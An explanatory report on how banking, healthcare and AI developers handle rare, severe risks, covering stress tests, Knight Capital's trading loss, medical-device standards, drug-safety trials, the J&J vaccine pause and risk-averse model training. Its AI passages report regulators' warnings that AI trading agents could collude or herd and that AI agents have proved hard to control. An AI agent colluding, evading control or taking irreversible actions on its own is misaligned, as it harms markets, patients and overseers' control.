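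The European Banking Authority's 2018 guidelines follow the same approach. Banks start from a defined outcome, such as the collapse of their business model, and look for scenarios that would produce it. They can also use these scenarios to test their recovery plans, which describe what they would do if they came close to failure.

A reverse stress test resembles the premortem described earlier and shares its weaknesses. It depends on what the bank's staff can imagine and are willing to say. Managers may also prefer to blame the failure on an event so extreme that they couldn't be expected to prepare for it. The test has no standard scenario for comparing banks and no automatic effect on capital, so its usefulness depends heavily on whether supervisors challenge the answers. Banks rarely publish the results, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the method works.

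### When the crisis was worse than the test

The most expensive stress test failure involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed much of the American mortgage market. Their regulator set part of their capital requirement using a published model and a severe housing scenario. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government had to take them over in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the test failed mainly because it assumed too mild a fall in house prices and because the regulator had never updated the model, even as the mortgage market changed.

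European regulators had a similar experience. In July 2010, Ireland's two largest banks passed an EU-wide stress test, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the next test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

A severe scenario can also test for the wrong risk. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and its depositors withdrew their money. It had not yet taken part in the Fed's test, but the test would probably not have revealed the problem, because the main scenarios at the time had a recession with very low short-term rates. The main 2026 scenario also has falling rates, and making its recession deeper wouldn't reveal a bank's exposure to rising rates.

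Banks survived the 2020 shock even though unemployment reached almost 15% that April, above the 10% peak in the Fed's stress test scenario for the year. But governments and central banks gave households, companies and markets enormous support, so the episode doesn't show how banks would have coped without that support.

The market for UK government bonds, known as gilts, provides better evidence. In 2022, pension funds and insurers had to sell so many gilts within a week that the market stopped working properly and the Bank of England stepped in. Regulators then required the funds behind much of this selling to keep larger buffers. In spring 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East, hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts, and the market continued to function. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes this partly to the stronger buffers, but the hedge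 funds also spread their sales over a month, and other investors were willing to buy.

Banks can also learn to predict their stress test results. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test. A bank that can predict its result can choose assets for which the models project low losses. In the 2026 test, for example, the average loss was 17.1% on credit cards and 1.5% on ordinary domestic mortgages, so moving $10 billion from cards to mortgages would cut the projected loss from $1.71 billion to $150 million. This makes the bank safer if the models are right, but if they underestimate mortgage losses, as many models did before 2008, many banks end up with the same hidden weakness. This is the main danger in giving banks more information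 about the Fed's models, although greater openness also lets outsiders find mistakes.

### What the capital costs

Higher capital requirements can reduce lending, particularly if banks meet them by shrinking. In 2011, European regulators told some banks to raise their capital ratios but not others. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, found that the affected banks mostly cut their risky assets instead of raising money from shareholders. Companies that depended on these banks then invested less and grew more slowly.

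The effect on the whole economy may be smaller, because other lenders can lend instead. In *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (2020), Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues found that the American banks most affected by stress tests moved small-business lending away from riskier areas and charged more for it. Total credit didn't fall, because smaller banks took a larger share of the lending. Borrowers who had to change lender or pay a higher rate were still worse off.

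The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee recently lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. At the new level, £1 billion of capital supports about £7.7 billion of those assets, up from about £7.1 billion. In evidence to the Treasury Committee, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, attributed about half of the reduction to better measurement of risk under the new Basel rules. The other half reversed an earlier allowance for UK banks becoming more important to the global financial system, which hadn't happened.

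The economists John Vickers and David Aikman think the cut was a mistake. Bailey said they see more capital as a strength that supports growth, while banks argue that less capital would increase growth. The disagreement is partly about what happens when a bank fails. The UK now has a procedure for winding up failed banks at their investors' expense, and the Bank thinks this reduces the capital banks need by about 5 percentage points. Without it, the earlier benchmark would have been 19%. According to Bailey, Vickers and Aikman don't fully believe the procedure would work. Ramsden pointed to the 2023 rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm, which put no public money at risk, but that bank was much smaller than those at the centre of a crisis.

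Ramsden also saw no sign that a shortage of capital was holding back lending overall. If that is right, the lower benchmark won't increase lending much, so there is little benefit to weigh against the extra risk.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Capital gives a bank time to recover from losses that build up over months, but an automated system can lose that capital much faster. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly used up its capital. A competitor later acquired the firm.

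The cause was a software update in which engineers installed new trading code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using years before, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched it on. When trading opened, the eighth server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them malfunction too.

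The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already had a rule for this kind of danger, the market-access rule it adopted in 2010. The rule requires firms that connect directly to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them, and to block any order that would take the firm or its customer over a preset financial limit or that looks like a mistake because of its price or size. The SEC found that Knight's controls fell short and fined the firm $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders.

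A pre-trade limit is useful because it works whatever the cause of the failure. To set one, Knight only had to decide how large a position it could afford to hold by accident, without foreseeing that an old function would start running on one server. But a tight limit may block legitimate orders on a busy day, when customers most need to trade.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use Knight to show how much a faster response could be worth. They split the expected loss into three factors:

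expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average size of the harm

Better testing reduces the first factor. The second rises with the level of automation, but human approval and automatic cut-offs reduce it. Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight, including a halt within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million.

That figure depends on probabilities that no one can estimate from a single event. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure leads to harm, then infer from the $440 million loss that the update had a 98% chance of failing, which treats the actual loss as an average. If only one update in 1,000 failed, the expected loss would have been $450,000 per update, and Knight could still have lost $440 million that morning. A simpler estimate doesn't need these probabilities. Knight lost nearly $10 million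 a minute on average, so stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $49 million, if it built up at a steady rate.

### American guidance on models and AI

Knight's code followed fixed instructions, but banks also use statistical models to approve loans, detect fraud and measure risk. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing these models with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to give more scrutiny to models that affect more money or more important decisions. Under the guidance, banks should test a model before using it, have independent experts challenge it, and compare its outputs with what actually happens. They should also consider whether several models share data or assumptions that could make them fail together.

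This is sensible advice, although a few years of good results provide almost no evidence about a very rare error. The guidance says that serious risk can remain even after rigorous testing. It suggests limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely when a bank needs to start using it before the tests are complete.

The new guidance isn't binding. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

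The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the regulators consider both new and quickly changing. It still covers older kinds of machine learning. A bank that uses one of these to score loan applications therefore has detailed advice on testing it, but if the bank gives the same job to a language model, it has to rely on its general risk-management practices. The guidance doesn't cover simple rule-based software either, so a bank with an order system like Knight's might not have to treat it as a model.

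Regulators have reason to wait, since detailed advice on AI agents could quickly become outdated, and banks might follow it instead of looking for new dangers. But the exclusion leaves banks with less specific guidance on the least familiar systems than on others. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the three agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

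### AI scenarios at the Bank of England

UK policymakers have debated whether AI needs its own stress test. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must run AI-specific tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". She agreed that stress tests and scenarios were valuable, especially because nobody knows how AI will develop, but she didn't promise a separate test. Instead, the Bank would examine a wide range of possible outcomes from AI and include them in its existing stress tests. It was also adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber-attacks and other disruptions.

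The Bank is also studying whether AI trading agents might herd, meaning that many buy or sell at the same time. Funds that use the same AI model could herd for the same reason that copies of a model can fail together. The gilt market coped with large sales over a month in 2026 but not with smaller sales over a week in 2022, so agents that react within seconds could do more damage than people even if they sell no more.

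To investigate this, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, on Project Logos, which studies how agents built on language models manage investments in a simulated market. According to the Bank of England's July report, trading firms so far use their more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk tasks. Simulation is therefore one of the few ways to study herding before it can cause losses, but it will be a good guide only if the simulated agents behave like those that firms eventually use. Breeden also suggested that the work could explore how to design agents' goals to take account of the public interest.

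The same report considers how AI could change cyber-attacks on banks. In its most hopeful scenario, banks use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software faster than attackers can exploit them. In another, large banks protect themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once. In the worst, attackers get powerful models quickly, unfixed weaknesses pile up, and an attack spreads through payments and trading. The Bank calls these scenarios indicative and doesn't try to predict which will happen. In all of them, firms have to update their software much more often, so that is worth preparing for.

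Each software update can also introduce a serious mistake, as happened at Knight. According to the report, Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times the usual number. If a bank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake per update, going from 100 updates a year to 2,000 raises its yearly chance of at least one such mistake from about 1% to about 18%. But if the bank slows down to test each update more carefully, its weaknesses stay open to attackers for longer.

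The Bank tells firms to base their recovery plans on scenarios that are "severe but plausible", and it warns that AI may be making faster and more widespread disruption plausible. Someone has to judge what counts as plausible, so these plans can miss events that seem too unlikely. Reverse stress tests can help because firms start with the damage and assess its likelihood later.

In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a more direct test of AI. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The Bank will include an advanced AI scenario in its 2027 test of how financial firms respond to cyber-attacks and disruption and how they restore services, according to Business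 Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

Regulators are also testing themselves. An exercise planned for December 2026 will examine how the authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once. In October, an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud computing provider, a common-cause failure that could affect many banks on the same day. The Treasury Committee also wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct financial oversight by the end of 2026. The government already had the powers to do so, but as of April it had not used them for any provider.

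The 2027 test only partly meets the committee's request, because it covers disruption to services and the committee asked about shocks to markets. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a similar warning from the whole committee about agents at different firms reacting to the same information. A test of how quickly each bank can restore its systems wouldn't reveal that danger, because every agent could be working as its owner intended.

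## How healthcare regulators treat rare and serious harm

Healthcare regulators do most of their work before a product reaches patients, because no reserve can make up for a death the way a bank's reserves can cover a financial loss. They ask device makers to trace how a product could hurt someone, and drug makers to collect enough data to rule out a harm of a stated size. Hospitals look for weak points in their own procedures. Some harms are too rare for these methods to find, so a regulator may have to decide whether to stop a product that people are already using.

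### From hazard to harm

The main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software, is ISO 14971. Its current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), sets out a sequence of three terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard, and harm is the injury that may follow. For the triage system, the sequence could look like this:

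| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software gives a falsely low risk of a heart attack |
| Hazardous situation | A doctor sends home a patient who is having a heart attack |
| Harm | The patient dies |

The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but manufacturers don't have to multiply the two. If a death counts as 1,000 times as bad as a rash, a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and a 1 in 100 chance of a rash have the same expected loss. A manufacturer that keeps severity separate can accept the risk of a rash and still work to reduce the risk of death. Many manufacturers draw up a grid of severity against probability and mark which cells are acceptable.

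ISO requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify levels, so each manufacturer decides how much weight to give a rare death. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies to write these criteria down before they first evaluate the risks, which makes it harder to change them after seeing the results.

Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* also splits the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a program that recommends one of five drugs has failed, and 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If the fault makes the program always choose drug A, P1 is 100% and the chance of an allergic reaction is 1%. If it makes the program choose at random, P1 is 20% and the chance falls to 0.2%.

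Suppose a fault makes the triage software label every patient "well". Of 1,000 patients with chest pain, 20 are having a heart attack. If doctors catch half of these without the software's help, the other 10 go home, so P1 is 1%. If one missed heart attack in ten is fatal, P2 is 10% and the fault kills one patient in 1,000. Separating P1 from P2 is useful because safeguards can affect them differently. A second blood test lowers P1, and a phone call to the patient that evening lowers P2.

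### Assuming that the software fails

That calculation assumed the fault would occur. To get the overall risk, a manufacturer would also need the probability of the fault, and there is no agreed method for estimating it. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume a probability of 100%. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device companies, some auditors thought this applied to every risk calculation, which would make most stand-alone software unacceptable. The 2015 version clarified that the assumption applies only when a manufacturer assigns software to a safety class.

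Johner Institute's *Safety class IEC 62304* describes three classes of software. Class A software can't injure anyone, class B software can't injure anyone seriously, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers have to document and test class C software most thoroughly, and unclassified software counts as class C. The triage system also starts in class C, because a missed heart attack can kill a patient, even if the software rarely fails.

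A manufacturer can lower the class only with a safeguard outside the software, such as a doctor who checks the result before anyone acts on it. The manufacturer must also show that the safeguard works, usually by testing it with real users. A module that monitors another module of the same software may reduce the risk but can't lower the class, since both could fail together.

The FDA applies a stricter test when it decides how much documentation to ask for. Under its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), companies should submit more detailed design and test records if a flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. They have to judge this risk before counting any safeguards. The maker of the triage system might argue that a doctor reviews every discharge. That review could lower the system's class under IEC 62304, but it would not affect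 the FDA's test.

The FDA uses "probable" only to exclude purely hypothetical risks, much as Gardiner limited maximin to realistic outcomes, so the standard is easier to meet than it sounds. The FDA also goes further than IEC 62304 by suggesting that companies that can't estimate the probability of a software failure set it to 1 in the risk assessment itself, because an unrealistically low guess could lead to the wrong safeguards.

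Ignoring probability like this would be a poor way to decide whether patients should have a device, because almost any useful device could kill someone. It does much less harm when deciding how closely to examine a device, because if the software turns out to be reliable, the company has only done some unnecessary paperwork. The Johner Institute thinks even this extra work is small, since arguing about the class can take more time than a lower class would save, and it advises companies to develop all their software to the class C standard.

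The assumption fits AI less well than ordinary software. The 2006 rule was about software that departs from its specification, but a statistical model can miss heart attacks while working exactly as specified. If the triage system catches 90% of heart attacks, as its maker promised, it will miss 2 of the 20 among every 1,000 patients even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 14971 still covers those misses, because its definition of a hazard doesn't require a malfunction.

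The planned new edition of IEC 62304 would have two classes instead of three. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that it may not appear until 2029. An earlier draft of the new edition kept the sentence about assuming failure.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

We have better data on medicines than on software faults because companies test medicines on thousands of people. Even so, a trial in which nobody suffers a particular harm doesn't show that the harm never happens. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published a simple rule for this case: if none of n patients suffered the harm, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges every surgeon to learn this rule.

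The rule comes from asking how high the true rate p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths could still have a death rate of 3%.

The upper limit is easy to misuse because it is the top of the plausible range, and the discharge calculation needs an average. If the hospital has sent home 60 patients of an unfamiliar kind and none had a heart attack, the limit is 5%. Putting 5% into the calculation gives an expected loss of 50, far above the 12 for observation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions.

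Its remedy is a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior describing how plausible each rate seemed before the data came in, then updates it with the data. Priors meant to express no knowledge can lead to conflicting decisions. With 60 clean discharges, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimated rate of 1.6%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.8%. The break-even probability is 1.2%, so observation is better under the first prior and discharge is better under the second. The paper recommends basing the prior on what people know. If similar patients have a rate of about 0.5%, and the hospital gives that knowledge as much weight as 200 patients' records, the average falls to about 0.4% and discharge is clearly better.

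That is good advice for a hospital, but a regulator has reason to prefer the upper limit, because the company applying for approval would choose the prior and has a financial stake in the result.

### Ruling out a rise in heart risk

The rule of three suits harms that patients would almost never suffer without the drug. Heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so a company has to compare patients who take its drug with patients who don't. In 2007 an analysis by Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, to 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The drug's maker had won approval by showing that it lowered blood sugar.

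The FDA responded with *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance for the whole class of drugs. Companies had to estimate a risk ratio, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the drug divided by the rate without it. They also had to calculate the ratio's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data. To apply for approval, a company needed the upper end of this range to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

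A best estimate of no added risk was therefore not enough. With a and b events in two groups of equal size, the upper limit is approximately

(a / b) × exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

If both groups have the same number of events, the estimated ratio is exactly 1, but the limit depends on how many there are.

| Events in each group | Estimated ratio | Upper limit | Result under the 2008 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
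| 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | Not enough evidence to apply |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Approval possible, with another trial afterwards |
| 150 | 1.0 | 1.25 | Approval possible, usually with no further heart trial |

The FDA also noted that an upper limit just under 1.8 would not be reassuring if the estimated ratio was 1.5. A large trial could produce such a result, and the lower limit would then be about 1.25, so the data would point to real harm.

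These limits still allow considerable harm. If 2% of patients have a heart attack or stroke each year, a ratio of 1.3 means 6 more per 1,000 patients, or 6,000 a year among a million users. A stricter limit would have needed much larger trials. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing, a company needs about 120 events for the 1.8 limit and 610 for the 1.3 limit. At 2% a year, 610 events take about 30,000 patient-years, or 10,000 people followed for three years. According to The Hospitalist's *Diabetes medications and cardiovascular outcome trials*, the guidance raised the required exposure to a new drug from 250 patient-years to more than 15,000.

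In October 2018 the FDA's outside advisers voted 10–9 to keep the requirement, as AJMC's *Time for a New Goalpost in Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials, Kosiborod Suggests* reports. The FDA withdrew it anyway in March 2020, explaining that none of the trials had found an increase in heart attacks or other events caused by blocked arteries, and that some had found a reduction.

The draft that replaced it, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no fixed limit on the risk ratio. The FDA instead asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking the drug for a year and 500 for two years. It also asks companies to include at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of the 1,500 patients had in their first year could still affect 1 in 500. The FDA can ask for more data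 if a particular drug raises a concern.

It is hard to say whether the 2008 guidance was too cautious. It made new drugs slower and more expensive to develop. Concerns about rosiglitazone also later looked weaker, so the FDA lifted its restrictions on that drug in 2013. But a clean record doesn't prove the trials were unnecessary, since companies may have dropped doubtful drugs once they knew they would have to test them.

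The trials also produced unexpected results. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) calls the consistent heart and kidney benefits of two newer drug classes, SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 drugs, the most remarkable discovery. Doctors now prescribe some of these drugs to protect the heart. One trial found a harm outside its main measure, with 3.5% of patients taking saxagliptin hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% of those taking a placebo. The FDA's advisers later stressed that companies should look beyond blocked arteries. A cost-benefit analysis in 2008 would have included the price of the trials but probably neither of these findings.

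### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine because of a rare clotting risk that no trial before approval could have measured. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in its main trial. Even if none of them had developed a clot of this kind, the trial could only have shown, by the rule of three, that the rate was below about 1 in 7,000 with 95% confidence. The true rate was a few per million.

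On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48, out of about 6.8 million people vaccinated, had developed clots in the veins of the brain together with low platelet counts, and one had died. Officials wanted time to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse.

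The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By then they knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million vaccinated people. All 15 were women. The rate among vaccinated women aged 18 to 49 was about 7 per million, eight times the average suggested by the first six cases. That average covered everyone vaccinated, so it greatly understated the risk to these women.

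The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women of that age would prevent about 297 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from COVID-19, while causing the 7 clotting cases. On those figures, the vaccine was better than no vaccine even for the group at greatest risk of clotting. But Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5% of the doses given in the country, and most Americans could instead get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, which didn't cause this kind of clot.

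The harm done by the pause depended on how many people never got another vaccine. If three in 15 clotting cases are fatal, switching a million women under 50 to another vaccine avoids about 1.4 deaths. That gain disappears if 23% of them go unvaccinated as a result. Measured by hospital admissions, it disappears at only 2.4%. The break-even point was far lower still for people over 50, because they were at much higher risk from COVID-19 and much lower risk from the clots. A pause limited to younger women might have worked better, but six cases were too few to be sure that only younger women were at risk.

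Evidence on public trust is mixed. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%, while opinions of the other two vaccines barely changed. In an Axios-Ipsos poll, nearly nine in ten people called the pause responsible. Vaccinations fell from about 3.4 million a day in mid-April to about 2 million a day in mid-May, but the most willing people had already had their doses, so the pause wasn't the only cause. It's also unclear how trust would have changed if officials had not paused the vaccine and reporters had found the cases.

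South Africa also paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, although none of its roughly 290,000 vaccinated health workers had developed the clots. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a rate of up to 10 per million. But South Africa was using no other vaccine, so the pause meant that health workers could not get vaccinated until the program restarted about two weeks later.

In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who couldn't or wouldn't take another one. It had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, about 3 cases per million doses. The risk for each person was no worse than in April 2021, when the FDA had let vaccination resume, but by 2022 other vaccines were plentiful, so keeping this one in general use had less benefit.

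### Two teams, two lists

Many hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering, because they can't run a trial of every procedure. A team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then works on the failures with the highest numbers first. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to study high-risk processes before anything had gone wrong, and FMEA became a common way to do it.

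The multiplication can bury a rare, severe harm. Take two failures in the discharge process, with made-up scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory mislabels a blood sample and a heart attack patient goes home | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| The triage system stops for ten minutes and patients wait longer | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |

The team would fix the delay first. The scores are only rankings, so multiplying them doesn't give an expected loss. A severity of 10 may be thousands of times as bad as a 3, and an occurrence of 8 may be thousands of times as frequent as a 2. A version developed for American veterans' hospitals reduces this problem. The team checks whether each low-scoring failure could make the whole process fail by itself, and keeps it on the list if it could.

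The scores also depend on who gives them. Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber had two teams from the same British hospital group separately analyze the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17% were common to both. The teams also gave markedly different scores, so they would have spent the hospital's money on different problems. In a follow-up study, the researchers found that the results matched the hospital's incident reports poorly, although many errors never appear in such reports.

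The small overlap suggests that both teams missed many failures. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same arithmetic works here. If two teams list 50 failures each and share about 15, the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 15, or about 167, of which they have found 85. The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to spot, which is unlikely, so the true total is probably higher.

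This is a serious weakness in a method for setting priorities. It matters less if a hospital uses FMEA to collect failure scenarios, as in a premortem, because a second team then adds to the list.

### Rules for clinical AI in 2026

The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, mostly for reading medical images. It reviews them under the same software rules as other devices, but also asks about the data behind the model and the steps taken to find its biases. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so a company can update its model within agreed limits without a new application. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA advised companies to report how well a model works for different patient groups and to plan for monitoring it once it is in use.

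Some software that advises doctors is exempt from this review. Under a 2016 law, it isn't a medical device if it doesn't analyze images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, gives recommendations to a health professional, and lets that person independently review the basis for them. The FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026 and no longer plans to regulate software just for offering a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

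Those conditions depend on whether a doctor has the time and information to notice an error, not on how bad the error could be. The FDA holds that doctors making urgent decisions often don't have the time, so a system that advises on discharging patients with chest pain would probably still count as a device. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption. The law also lets the FDA bring exempt software back under regulation, but only if it finds that the particular software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health.

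The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as ISO 14971. Touzet and colleagues trace this wording to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many international product safety standards. Much like ISO 14971, the Act requires companies with high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use, not by an estimate of how often they fail, and lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

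These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready. The EU's medical device rules still apply, and they put software in the highest risk class if the decisions it informs could cause death.

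### Finance's measures in the clinic

Neither the FDA nor the EU tells companies which metric to monitor once a clinical AI system is in use. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes an approach borrowed from finance, in which hospitals would track three things over time: how well a model's probabilities match patient outcomes; how much harm its worst failures do, measured by CVaR (another name for expected shortfall); and how much worse its decisions have turned out than the best ones in hindsight. If any of these passed a preset limit, doctors would review more of the system's decisions or switch it off.

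Chakraborty illustrates this by simulating a model for 12 months while the outcome it predicts gradually changes in frequency. The model's ability to rank patients stays about the same, with an AUC of 0.83, but its calibration error grows from 0.02 to 0.12 and its expected shortfall from 0.08 to 0.28. Both pass their limits by month six. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed both increases. The simulation shows that such a failure is possible, but it was built to contain one, and Chakraborty doesn't explain how a hospital should choose the limits.

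Chakraborty defines the measure as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk, which can also include more than the worst outcomes. For the original patient, with a 2% chance of a heart attack, the 5% value at risk of discharge is zero. Since no loss is below zero, the formula averages all losses and gives 20, the ordinary expected loss. The standard calculation averages exactly the worst 5% and gives 400.

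Even the standard version of expected shortfall adds nothing to the average when harm is rare enough. If fewer than 5% of patients suffer any loss, the worst 5% of cases contain all the harm, and expected shortfall is always 20 times the average loss. Equivalent alarms set on the two measures would go off at the same time.

Expected shortfall becomes useful when common small losses can hide large ones. Suppose the triage system keeps 30% of patients, at a loss of 12 each, and sends home 0.5% with a heart attack, at a loss of 1,000 each. The average loss per patient is 8.6. After an update, the system keeps only 13.3% and sends home 0.7% with a heart attack. The average stays at 8.6 because the saved beds offset the extra missed heart attacks, but the expected shortfall rises from about 111 to 150.

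A hospital would need a lot of data to detect that change. Among 1,000 patients, it is the difference between five missed heart attacks and seven, which could easily be chance. Chakraborty acknowledges that clinical outcomes are sparse and often incomplete, since a patient who goes home may never report what happened next. The hospital would have to follow up with discharged patients before it could calculate any of these measures.

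## Building and testing AI systems for rare failures

Suppose a company builds the triage system on a language model and lets it work as an agent, so it can read records, book beds and discharge patients by itself. Mistakes at every stage of this work can lead to a rare, severe failure. The company may train the model for good average performance, test it on too few cases to see its worst failures, or count a lucky result as a success. It may also let the agent take actions that nobody can undo.

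### Training on the worst answers

Developers usually shape a language model's behavior with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to a prompt, a separate program scores them by imitating people's preferences, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training aims to maximize the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

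In an average, good answers can make up for dangerous ones. Suppose one version of a model gives 100 answers, of which 95 score 10 and 5 score −50, for an average of 7. A more cautious version gives 100 answers that all score 6. Training to maximize the average score favors the first version, although its worst 5% of answers average −50.

Risk-averse training raises the average score of the worst answers instead. This is expected shortfall applied to scores, so higher is better. For the worst share α (alpha) of answers, a program can calculate it as

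ES = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of t − (1/α) × average of max(0, t − score)

Answers above the threshold carry no penalty. Any shortfall below it is multiplied by 1/α, which is 20 if α is 5%. For the first version of the model, a threshold of 10 gives 10 − 20 × (0.05 × 60) = −50, which is the correct value.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this formula to train a single model whose users can choose α afterwards. For comparison, they trained copies of a very small model with an older method that fixes α in advance. The table shows how two of those copies did on two tasks, one rewarding positive film reviews and the other harmless answers.

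| Task | Trained on the worst | Score on the worst 20% | Score on the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive reviews | 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Harmless answers | 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Harmless answers | 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

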